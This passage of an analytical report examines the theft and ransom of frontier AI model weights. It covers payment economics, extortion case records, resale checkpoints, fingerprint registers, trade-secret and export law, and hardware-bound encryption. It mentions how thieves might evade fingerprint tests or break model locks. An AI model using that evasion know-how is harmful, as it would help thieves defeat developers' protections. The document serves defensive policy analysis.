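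A thief can at least prove the theft to the developer more easily than to a buyer, who has to worry about fakes, because the developer can compare a small sample of the stolen weights with its own file.

### What the promise is worth

Let L be the developer's loss if the thief publishes the weights, a the chance that he publishes if the developer refuses to pay, and b the chance that he publishes even if it pays. Paying lowers the expected loss from a × L to b × L, so the developer should pay at most

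**(a − b) × L**

If L is $1 billion, a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, the limit is $100 million, and each further drop of 0.1 in b raises it by $100 million. If the promise is worthless, b equals a and the limit is zero, however large L is. The limit therefore depends mostly on how much the developer trusts the criminal's promise.

The victim may also doubt the threat to publish the weights, because publishing would ruin their price and a thief who still hopes to sell them has a good reason to hold back. But a thief who has given up on a sale loses nothing by publishing, and a gang with other victims may do it to make its next threat more believable.

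The developer would find out if the thief published the weights, but it would probably never learn of a private sale or of someone running the model in secret. A promise not to do those things is therefore worth less than a promise not to publish.

A thief who keeps a copy can also demand a second payment. Suppose L halves every six months as newer models overtake the stolen one. Six months after the first payment, the same chances would justify paying up to another $50 million. A developer that didn't expect the second demand could therefore end up paying $150 million for protection it valued at $100 million. To avoid this, it should offer no more than $50 million the first time if it expects another demand.

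But the fall in L also makes delay valuable. Even if the thief were certain to publish the weights eventually, a payment that delayed publication from today until six months from now would save the developer $500 million. A promise not to publish can therefore be worth something to the developer even if the thief later breaks it, as long as the thief waits long enough. A museum gains nothing comparable when a thief keeps its painting for another six months.

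L covers only the developer's own losses. If publication let others misuse the model, much of the harm would fall on the public, and a developer that considered only its own losses would pay too little to prevent it. A government might then want the developer to pay in this one case, even if it generally wanted companies to refuse so that extortion stopped being profitable.

### Whether a gang would keep its word

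A gang that cheats victims who pay should find it harder to collect from the next ones, so it has some reason to keep its promises. In 2019 Edward Cartwright, Julio Hernandez-Castro and Anna Cartwright adapted economists' models of kidnapping to ransomware, malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They stressed that each victim's decision affects other victims. The two Cartwrights and Tom Meurs later modeled attacks in which the gang also threatens to publish the files. In that model the victim doesn't know whether the gang copied anything, and the gang doesn't know how much the files matter to the victim.

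The argument about reputation comes down to a simple condition. Let G be what the gang gains by cheating, F the future ransoms it would lose if people found out, and c the chance that they find out. The gang keeps its promise if

**G < c × F**

Suppose a gang expects another $50 million in ransoms and has a one in five chance of being caught if it breaks a promise not to sell stolen data. Cheating would then cost it an expected $10 million in future ransoms. That would deter it from selling customer records for $100,000, but not from selling weights to a government for $100 million, which is Banerjee's guess at what one might pay. A secret sale is also less likely to be discovered. So even if criminals are fairly reliable about ordinary data, a developer shouldn't assume they would be reliable about weights.

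A gang's reputation offers a victim little protection if the gang values the ransom more, as a group called ALPHV evidently did in 2024. Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the United States, paid the group $22 million in bitcoin. ALPHV then shut down and apparently kept the whole sum, cheating the partner who had carried out the attack. The partner said he still had the data, and within weeks a second group, RansomHub, was demanding money for it.

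PowerSchool, which sells software to schools, paid a ransom after a hacker copied records of students and teachers in December 2024. It received a video that appeared to show someone deleting the data. In May 2025 several school districts got new demands over the same records.

The best-known evidence that extortionists keep data after being paid comes from LockBit, once the most active ransomware group. In February 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency and its foreign partners took over LockBit's systems and found data belonging to victims who had paid. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims, recalls in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that many lawyers and security specialists had recommended paying LockBit because it had a strong financial incentive to honour its deals. Coveware also describes the June 2026 theft of customer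 records from the software company Klue. Somebody reportedly paid a ransom to have the records deleted, but a separate criminal group turned out to have samples of the data and the names of the affected companies.

A developer would face the same problem if several people took part in the theft. Each could have a copy, and a promise from one would not bind the others.

LockBit kept copies of data after victims paid, but it may never have published many of those copies. Kept promises rarely make the news, so these cases can't show how often gangs break their promises. The cases still make it unwise to assume that b is close to zero, especially as the police found LockBit's copies only by taking over its computers.

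Secrecy can also fail if the extortionists' own messages get out. In 2026 someone leaked the internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, which copies data without locking it. According to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), the chats identified several victims that had paid to keep their incidents private.

### How often victims pay for silence

In the second quarter of 2026, 15% of Coveware's clients paid when criminals had copied their data without locking it. That was a record low, down from the 19% that TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* gives for the third quarter of 2025. The rate rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026. Coveware also reports that nearly 80% of incidents end without a payment, but that figure probably covers all kinds of attack. If it covered only these cases, the payment rate would have risen from 15% to more than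 20%, which is not a slight increase.

The decline is clearer in the campaigns of Clop, a gang that has repeatedly used flaws in file-transfer software to copy data from many organisations at once. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) gives an estimate for the first campaign, and the later figures come from Veeam, Coveware's parent company.

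| Software that Clop exploited | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | More than 100 | Nearly 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | More than 2,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | Not given | None |

According to Coveware, victims in 2021 were unsure what the criminals had taken, and many saw payment as a practical way to make the problem go away. Victims now know that they usually have to notify regulators and customers even if they pay. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* quotes Coveware's view that paying to suppress stolen data has "de minimis to zero utility".

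Even at a 2.5% payment rate, the MOVEit attack produced about 50 paying victims, roughly twice as many as the Accellion attack. A gang with thousands of victims can tolerate a low payment rate, but a thief who has stolen one developer's weights has only one victim.

*Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that just under 21% of the security company GuidePoint's 29 negotiation clients paid in the third quarter of 2026, compared with half of 18 clients a year earlier. Only about six clients paid in the 2026 quarter, so the margin of error runs from roughly 10% to 38%. The figure also covers every kind of attack, and GuidePoint's clients tend to have severe cases. These independent data agree only loosely with Coveware's numbers.

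Victims pay more often when the criminal has something to give back. Sophos (2026), another security company, found that 48% of victims whose data attackers had encrypted (locked) paid. Some of the gap between that and Coveware's 15% comes from differences between the samples. Coveware says its payment rates are substantially lower than those in industry surveys, and credits its own services. In its figures for the third quarter of 2025, the payment rate was 23% for all attacks and 19% for those where data was only copied. Having something to return may therefore make less difference than the gap between 48% and 15%.

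Ransom payments seem to depend heavily on what the criminals copied. The Silent Ransom Group allegedly took $207 million from 27 law firms in six months (Paganini, 2026, *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files*), an average of $7.7 million per firm. Law firms have strong reasons to keep their clients' secrets out of the news. Payments of this size pushed up the average payment Coveware reported for the second quarter.

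Model weights are more like what Clop stole in its 2026 campaign against Windchill, a program that manufacturers use to manage product designs. Clop named about 71 victims and took mostly engineering files and product specifications. GuidePoint has confirmed no payments. According to Hinton, GuidePoint's explanation is that stolen intellectual property puts victims under less regulatory pressure than stolen customer data does. The lack of confirmed payments may also partly reflect that gangs often remove victims who pay from their lists. But GuidePoint's explanation makes sense, and it would apply to weights too, because stealing them doesn't expose customers' private data.

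A frontier model is worth far more than most product specifications, so a developer might pay a ransom where a manufacturer would not. The $100 million in the example would still be an unusually large payment. The average payment among Coveware's clients in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million, and the median was $400,000. But in 2024 the security company Zscaler reported that a group called Dark Angels had collected $75 million from a single victim.

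If a thief had a 15% chance of collecting $10 million from the developer, a ransom demand would be worth $1.5 million to him on average. A 1.5% chance of selling the weights to a government for $100 million would be worth the same. He could try both, but a ransom demand would reveal a theft the developer might otherwise never have noticed. The developer could then watch for the stolen model and warn the police. A thief with a real prospect of a secret sale would probably not demand a ransom.

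### The risks of collecting the money

An art thief eventually has to produce the painting, and police can wait for whoever brings it. Even the Tate's go-between had to carry a Turner into a hotel room. A data extortionist can negotiate from another country and take payment in cryptocurrency without ever meeting anyone. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says that most groups that launch cyberattacks on Britain for money operate from Russia, where British and American police can't arrest them.

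Anyone can read bitcoin's record of transactions, so ransom payments can be traced. In 2021 the US Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins that Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, had paid to a ransomware group a month earlier. Payments can also embarrass the victim. *US government body paid $1M in data-theft extortion* (Popa, 2026) describes how a leaked chat and a trail of bitcoin transactions exposed a payment to a group called Kairos. The trail revealed more about the payer than about the gang, and there were clues that pointed to Ohio.

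Some extortionists go to prison. Prosecutors charged Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old student in Massachusetts, over the PowerSchool theft, and a judge sentenced him to four years in 2025. Like the insiders who might steal weights, he lived where the police could arrest him.

The law also limits whom victims can pay. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, and paying a sanctioned person is already illegal. The US Treasury can fine a company for such a payment even if the company didn't know whom it was paying. An anonymous thief of model weights might well be working for a sanctioned state such as North Korea, so a developer's lawyers might block a payment that its managers wanted to make.

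On 3 December 2026 the UK government confirmed that it plans to ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. Medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send a further report after 28 days. The government intends to include these measures in a National Security Bill, so they are not yet law.

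An earlier version of the plan was stricter. Private victims would have had to tell officials before they paid, and officials could have blocked payments that broke sanctions (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). Victims will now have to disclose a payment only after they make it. The announcement did not mention the earlier "payment prevention regime". Martin adds that British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only this year.

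Under these plans, a British AI developer could still pay a ransom unless the government classed it as critical infrastructure. The government will tell organisations if they are in that class, but it won't publish the list. If thieves don't know that a developer is covered, the ban can stop it from paying without deterring the theft. When Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell which victims it covers, a government spokesperson did not respond. A public ban would deter thieves better because the developer would not have to convince them that it would refuse to pay.

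Which ransom demands the Bill covers will also depend on its wording. The Cabinet Office describes ransomware as malicious software that encrypts or steals data. An employee who copied the weights with his own login would not have used such software, so a narrow definition might not cover his demand. In any case, most frontier developers are American, and the United States has no general ban on ransom payments.

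### Demands against AI companies

Nobody has publicly reported a ransom payment for a frontier model's weights. Criminals have threatened AI companies over other material, and in one recent case they accessed some unfinished models.

In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP offered 450 of Mistral's code repositories for about $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The files totaled about five gigabytes and included code for training, fine-tuning and testing models. The group said it would publish everything for free if it didn't find a buyer soon. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had tampered with some of its developer tools, but said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

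TeamPCP's price is far below the sums people discuss for weights. Five gigabytes is too little to hold a large model, and source code is worth less than a ready-to-run model. The group had also attacked many targets at once and may have wanted a quick sale more than a good price. Still, code for training models can be strategically valuable, and this gang was willing to sell it for less than the price of a new car. Criminals who don't know any of the few serious buyers may be unable to get more.

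In November 2026 another group, The Gentlemen, listed Nvidia on its extortion site and started a ten-day countdown. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang* (2026) reported that the group had shown no stolen files or technical evidence. Nvidia would have had little reason to pay without proof that the group had copied anything.

| Company | What the criminals took or offered | Model weights | Money |
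|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, May 2026 | About five gigabytes of source code | None reported | About $25,000 asked, no payment reported |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Billing records, access credentials and datasets | Unfinished models of a few customers | No demand or payment reported |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | Nothing shown | None shown | No payment reported |

These cases are a poor guide to how often AI companies pay, because reporters would not find out about a payment that successfully bought silence. The companies have good reason to keep breaches quiet. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, lost its business with Meta because of a breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

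Criminals can also attack a developer's own copy of a model. In July 2026, *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on ENCFORGE, a program built to destroy AI model files. A developer without a backup could lose the model altogether, as a museum loses a painting. A frontier developer almost certainly has backups, so this threat should worry it less than a leak.

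Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, is the most relevant case. It disclosed two breaches in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the criminals had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. The secrets were credentials that let people or programs use an account. Investigators blamed the first breach on a well-known criminal group that works for money, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

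The group seems to have wanted access to AI models rather than copies of them. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's notice, reports that the attackers wanted tokens, the credentials that give access to models, so that they could resell that access through underground services. Customers of those services use the models, and the company whose tokens were stolen gets the bill. Some companies have run up more than $100,000 in unexpected charges in a day. Stolen access sells quickly to many small buyers, and the thief doesn't need a government customer or a victim willing to pay a ransom in return for a promise.

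## What it would take to keep stolen weights out of the market

Auction houses check a painting's history because selling a stolen one could cost them far more than they earn in commission. Companies that deal in AI models would need a similar reason to check for stolen weights, and something to check them against. As of 2026, these companies mostly check who their customers are, and none of the large ones has announced a routine check for stolen models.

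### Where a stolen model could be stopped

| Checkpoint | What it could check | Reason to check | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that host models | Whether an upload derives from a closed model | Legal claims, and the goodwill of developers who publish there | Scans for malicious code, removal after complaints |
| Cloud providers | Who rents the chips, and possibly what they run | Penalties under export rules | Checks on customers' identity and ownership |
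| Resellers of access | Whether the supplier may sell the model | Losing their accounts with developers | Contracts at reputable firms, little in the grey market |
| Business customers | Where a supplier's model came from | A court could order them to stop using it | Promises in contracts, signed model files |
| Chip makers | Who buys the chips and where they go | Penalties under export rules | Export licences and customer checks |

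Hosting sites are the closest equivalent of auction houses. They hold the complete file, so they could run the most reliable fingerprint tests, but they mostly wait for somebody to complain. When Miqu-70B appeared on Hugging Face in 2024, Mistral's chief executive suggested on the model's page that the uploader "might consider attribution" instead of demanding its removal, and the model stayed up. A developer would be more likely to demand removal if its best unreleased model were stolen. But removal does little good once people have downloaded copies, so a host would have to test large uploads before publishing them.

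Cloud providers don't normally look at what their customers run, and customers with secrets would object if they did. But providers increasingly have to find out who their customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November, requires data centres abroad to investigate who owns the companies they serve. An operator using advanced American chips now needs a licence to supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo.

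The rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 accelerator counts for about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The eight-accelerator server that could run a stolen trillion-weight model would reach about 1% of it, and a laboratory running 1,000 copies on 200 accelerators would reach about a quarter. The rule would therefore miss most private use of stolen weights, unless a data centre's other customers from the same countries pushed the total over the threshold.

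Stopping a stolen model at the resellers would be difficult. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes about six tenants of a Beijing office building who sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, and forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that some larger aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one connection, automatically hide details about the user.

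A stolen copy of Claude could be sold in this market without attracting notice, because customers already expect to get Claude from an unofficial seller. A fingerprint test alone could not show whether a reseller was running a stolen copy or forwarding requests to the real Claude, since both would produce the expected answers. The developer would also have to search its own records and its partners' for the test question. If the question never arrived, the reseller is probably running a copy.

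Business customers have more to lose, and a careful one asks its supplier to promise that it has the right to sell the model and will cover any losses if it doesn't. Since 2025, a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation for signing model files has also let buyers confirm who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, though a signature can't show that the signer had any right to the model. Many customers don't ask where a model came from, and Cursor's users learned the origin of Composer 2 only through an outsider.

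*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are easier to control than files because they are physical goods from a few manufacturers. Those manufacturers know who buys their chips but not which models the buyers run. Controlling chips helps against a thief who wants to serve millions of people, but much less against one who needs a single server.

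### A register of model fingerprints

The art trade's checks depend on shared lists of missing works, and developers could set up something similar for models. YouTube already has such a system for video and music, called Content ID, which compares uploads with reference files that copyright owners supply. No such register seems to exist for closed AI models, but it could work like this:

1. Each owner runs an agreed program on its model and deposits the result, including a sample of the weights that is far too small to run. For testing online services, it also deposits secret questions with the answers that only its model should give.
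2. A host runs the same program on a new upload and sends the result to the register, with its own name and the uploader's.
3. The register compares the two. If they look alike, an examiner compares the complete files and contacts the owner before the host removes anything.

Because a developer may never notice a theft, it should deposit its models in advance. A match would be fairly easy to interpret, because hardly anyone outside the developer and a few partners has a legitimate reason to hold a closed model's weights, whereas paintings change hands legitimately all the time. However, some developers would hesitate to reveal that an unreleased model exists, and a store of samples and secret questions from every leading company would itself be worth stealing.

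Testing only models large enough to be a frontier model would keep false matches rare. Comparing 100 registered models with all 2.9 million on Hugging Face would take 290 million comparisons, so even an error rate of one in a million would produce about 290 false matches. Most of those 2.9 million models are much too small to be a frontier model. If one in a thousand is large enough, the number of comparisons falls to 290,000 and the expected number of false matches to about 0.3.

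Owners don't strictly need a register to check public models for stolen weights, because they can download and test those models themselves. A register would help most where outsiders can't see the weights, such as when a company is about to buy a model from a supplier it doesn't know well.

Police publish photographs of stolen paintings as widely as they can, because anyone who sees one might recognise the painting, and the thief can't change how it looks without ruining it. Publishing a model's secret questions would instead help the thief, who could change how the stolen copy answers them without affecting its other abilities. Even asking the questions in private uses them up, since whoever runs the suspect service sees them. An owner with 200 questions who asks 20 at a time can run ten tests before repeating any.

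Comparisons of the weights depend less on secrecy, because a thief who reads the method Zhu and colleagues published still has to disguise patterns that run through billions of numbers. But a thief who could search the register freely might keep altering his copy until it stopped matching. To prevent this, the register would have to vet its users, record their searches and tell them very little about near misses, which would leave far fewer people looking out for a stolen model than for a stolen Vermeer.

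### What the law protects

Copyright law gives YouTube a strong reason to run Content ID. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that developers probably can't rely on copyright to protect their weights. American copyright requires a human author. People select the data and the training method, but a largely automated process sets the individual numbers in a model. Copyright also doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

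There is a reasonable argument that copyright protects weights. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, although hardly anyone can read it, and a thief who copies weights copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something programmers wrote, which weights are not. A developer could instead argue that its weights contain a copyrighted collection of training data. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would succeed, and developers have good reason not to try it, because authors who are suing them make much the same claim about what models contain. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but a thief can use other software.

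A lack of copyright would make it harder to get stolen weights removed from hosting sites. American law protects hosts from copyright claims if they promptly remove material after a valid notice, so hosts have a routine for handling these notices. Meta sent one to GitHub in March 2023, after LLaMA leaked. If weights have no copyright, a notice about them has no legal basis, though a cautious host may comply anyway.

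Trade-secret law fits closed weights much better, but it has no equivalent notice procedure for hosts. In 2018 a federal court in Massachusetts held that a website was immune from a federal trade-secret claim over something a user had posted. European law helps owners more because hosts there must process notices about any kind of illegal content.

The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, covers information that is valuable because others don't know it, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Careless security could therefore weaken a developer's claim. The Act makes it unlawful to acquire or use a secret if one knows, or has reason to know, that somebody obtained it improperly.

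A company that buys stolen weights in good faith has done nothing wrong at first, but continued use becomes unlawful once the owner tells it about the theft and offers convincing evidence. In exceptional circumstances, such as when the buyer has already invested heavily, a court can let it keep using the weights and pay a royalty, and European courts have a similar power. This exception would be harder to justify if the buyer could switch to a comparable open-weight model. An honest buyer of stolen weights usually loses the right to keep using them, much as an honest buyer of a stolen painting in New York usually loses the painting, but doesn't owe damages for the time before it had reason to know of the theft.

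A register would make it harder for buyers to plead ignorance. If companies routinely checked suppliers' models against it, a company that skipped the check and paid a suspiciously low price would struggle to show that it had no reason to know the model was stolen, much like a collector who never searched the art registers.

A stolen painting remains stolen however many people have seen it, but trade-secret law can stop protecting information once it is no longer secret. In 2004, a California appeals court found that code for unlocking DVDs had probably spread too widely online to remain a trade secret, and it lifted an order against a man who had posted it. The person who leaks a model would still be liable, but people who download it much later might not be.

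Contracts offer little extra help, because they bind only the people who agreed to them, and a buyer who gets weights from a thief has no agreement with the developer. Henderson and Lemley point out that even models that developers publish under a licence often reappear elsewhere with the terms changed or missing.

### Sanctions and export controls

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a US law of January 2023, applies even to foreigners who have not signed any agreement. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the law requires the government to sanction those "engaged in or benefiting from" significant theft of American trade secrets. A foreign company that knowingly bought stolen weights would seem to fit that description.

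The government first used the law in 2026, against a company that allegedly acted as a fence for stolen hacking tools. According to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*, the Russian company Operation Zero allegedly acquired tools developed exclusively for the American government and its allies, and resold them to at least one unauthorised user. The Treasury also sanctioned the company under a cybercrime order that freezes assets. The October sanctions over Linwei Ding's company were milder. They bar Americans from investing in the five Chinese entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, which would matter a great deal to a startup but not to an intelligence agency.

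Export controls on weights have had a short and confusing history.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Commerce Department introduces a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the rule |
| 12 June 2026 | It requires Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 |
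| 30 June 2026 | It ends that requirement |
| 19 November 2026 | It removes the control on weights from the regulations |

The January 2025 rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Open models were three to ten months behind closed ones, so most covered models would have become exempt within a year. The rule also set security conditions for storing covered weights abroad, which might have done more to prevent theft than the licence itself.

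The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* would have given cloud providers a part too. It advised them, when helping certain foreign companies train a covered model, to ask whether the customer meant to export it. An honest customer would have answered, but the question would have missed a thief, who would have had no need to train a model that was already trained.

None of this took effect in practice, because the department announced two days before the main compliance date that it would not enforce the rule. A year later GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, found that the rule was still legally in force and that the non-enforcement policy was also a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The November 2026 rule abolished the control and did not replace it with any general control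 on weights.

The closest thing to a successor was the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, which cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented for the department to treat access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that sending a prompt and getting an answer counts as an export, but says giving someone access to the weights probably does. The department ended the letter's controls after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). It could still send similar letters, and Mayer Brown suggests it might next publish a general control with technical thresholds.

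A new export control on weights would do little to stop thieves directly, since somebody willing to steal a model won't apply for a licence to export it. But it would give prosecutors another charge against an insider who sent weights abroad. It could also make legitimate companies more careful about where they store weights and whom they share them with.

### Locks that make a copy useless

Everything so far makes a stolen model easier to recognise or riskier to buy. A lock would stop the thief from running it at all, as Apple's lock stops a thief from using a stolen phone. Let k be the chance that a thief who has copied the files can actually run the model. The thief's sum then becomes

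**E = k·(s·P + r·R + U) − C − q·V**

Suppose a stolen model is worth $80 million to the thief for his own use, and the chance to sell it is worth another $20 million. A perfect register would remove only the $20 million. A lock that failed one time in ten would cut the expected value from $100 million to $10 million. The lock would also weaken a ransom demand, because a developer has little reason to fear the publication of a file that nobody can use.

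The most mature kind of lock encrypts the weights and ties them to approved hardware. The developer stores only the encrypted version. Before a server can load the weights, its chips send a signed statement identifying themselves and the software they are running. A separate system checks the statement against a list and, if it passes, releases the decryption key into a protected part of the chips' memory. Someone who copies the stored files gets only scrambled data.

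Nvidia has sold accelerators with this kind of protection since the H100, and large cloud companies rent them out. RAND recommended the approach for frontier weights in 2024, when it was still new for AI chips. Early versions protected a single accelerator better than the groups that a large model needs.

Such a lock can fail if the thief gets the key as well as the files, or gets the system to approve the wrong server. It offers less protection against insiders, because some of the developer's staff need to work with unencrypted weights. The hardware can also have flaws. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract secrets from memory that Intel's and AMD's processors were supposed to protect. This kind of attack matters most when the developer doesn't control the building where its model runs.

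The same technology also makes it harder for cloud providers to check for stolen models. Keeping a provider out of the protected memory prevents it from stealing an honest customer's model, but also from telling whether another customer is running a stolen one.

Another kind of lock is built into the model. Researchers have trained models that work properly only when the input contains a secret key, and have scrambled selected weights so that only the key restores them. Most of this work has used small models. These locks are vulnerable because the thief has the whole file and can experiment on it in private for as long as he likes. Related research tries to make open-weight models hard to adapt for harmful purposes. Henderson, who worked on one such method, acknowledges in a note to his article with Lemley that an attacker with unlimited resources and full access can always break the safeguards.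 These locks may still be worth having if they delay the thief by several months, because the model loses value in the meantime.

Apple's lock is harder to get around because the phone has to contact Apple before anyone can reactivate it, whereas a copied model can run on the thief's own computer without contacting anyone. To match this, chip makers would have to build accelerators that won't run any model without an approved signature. Everyone who trained a model would then need approval to run it, and the thief could still use older chips or chips from a manufacturer outside the scheme.

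### Uncooperative countries, disguised releases and honest developers

American courts and registers can't stop a company from using stolen weights in a country whose government does nothing about it. ABC News reports that China's commerce ministry responded to the sanctions on Ding's company by promising unspecified "necessary measures". Resellers in Beijing already ignore American developers' bans.

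Closing part of a market can lower prices in the rest of it, as New York's rules do for paintings in Geneva. Likewise, a Chinese company that hopes for customers or investors abroad would probably pay less for a model that would expose it to lawsuits and sanctions there. A military laboratory with no customers wouldn't have that concern, so a developer has to rely on locks and ordinary security to stop it.

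A company might also rename a stolen model, alter it and publish it as its own open-weight release. That would be an odd risk for a firm with a reputation to protect, because any rival could then run a fingerprint test on the complete file, which is when such tests work best. Proving the theft could still be slow, as the unresolved argument over Huawei's Pangu suggests, so a register would need examiners whom both sides trusted with their files. By the time they reported, thousands of people might have copies. The examiners would also miss a new model distilled from the stolen one.

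Requiring full provenance for every uploaded model would burden many innocent people, including hobbyists and students, because most models on Hugging Face have no stated parent. It would hardly affect a spy agency. The June directive showed how a broad control can harm people it wasn't aimed at. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Mayer Brown, a customer with employees in Canada sued the government.

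Licensing could also restrict free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include speech protections anyway. A private register could cause similar harm if a large developer used it to get a competitor's legitimate release taken down.

The best answer to these worries is to keep the checks narrow. A host could test only files large enough to be a frontier model, which would exempt a student's small model but also leave smaller secret models unprotected. It could compare those files only with closed models, and wait for an independent examiner's review before removing anything. Owners who made false claims could be required to pay for the damage.
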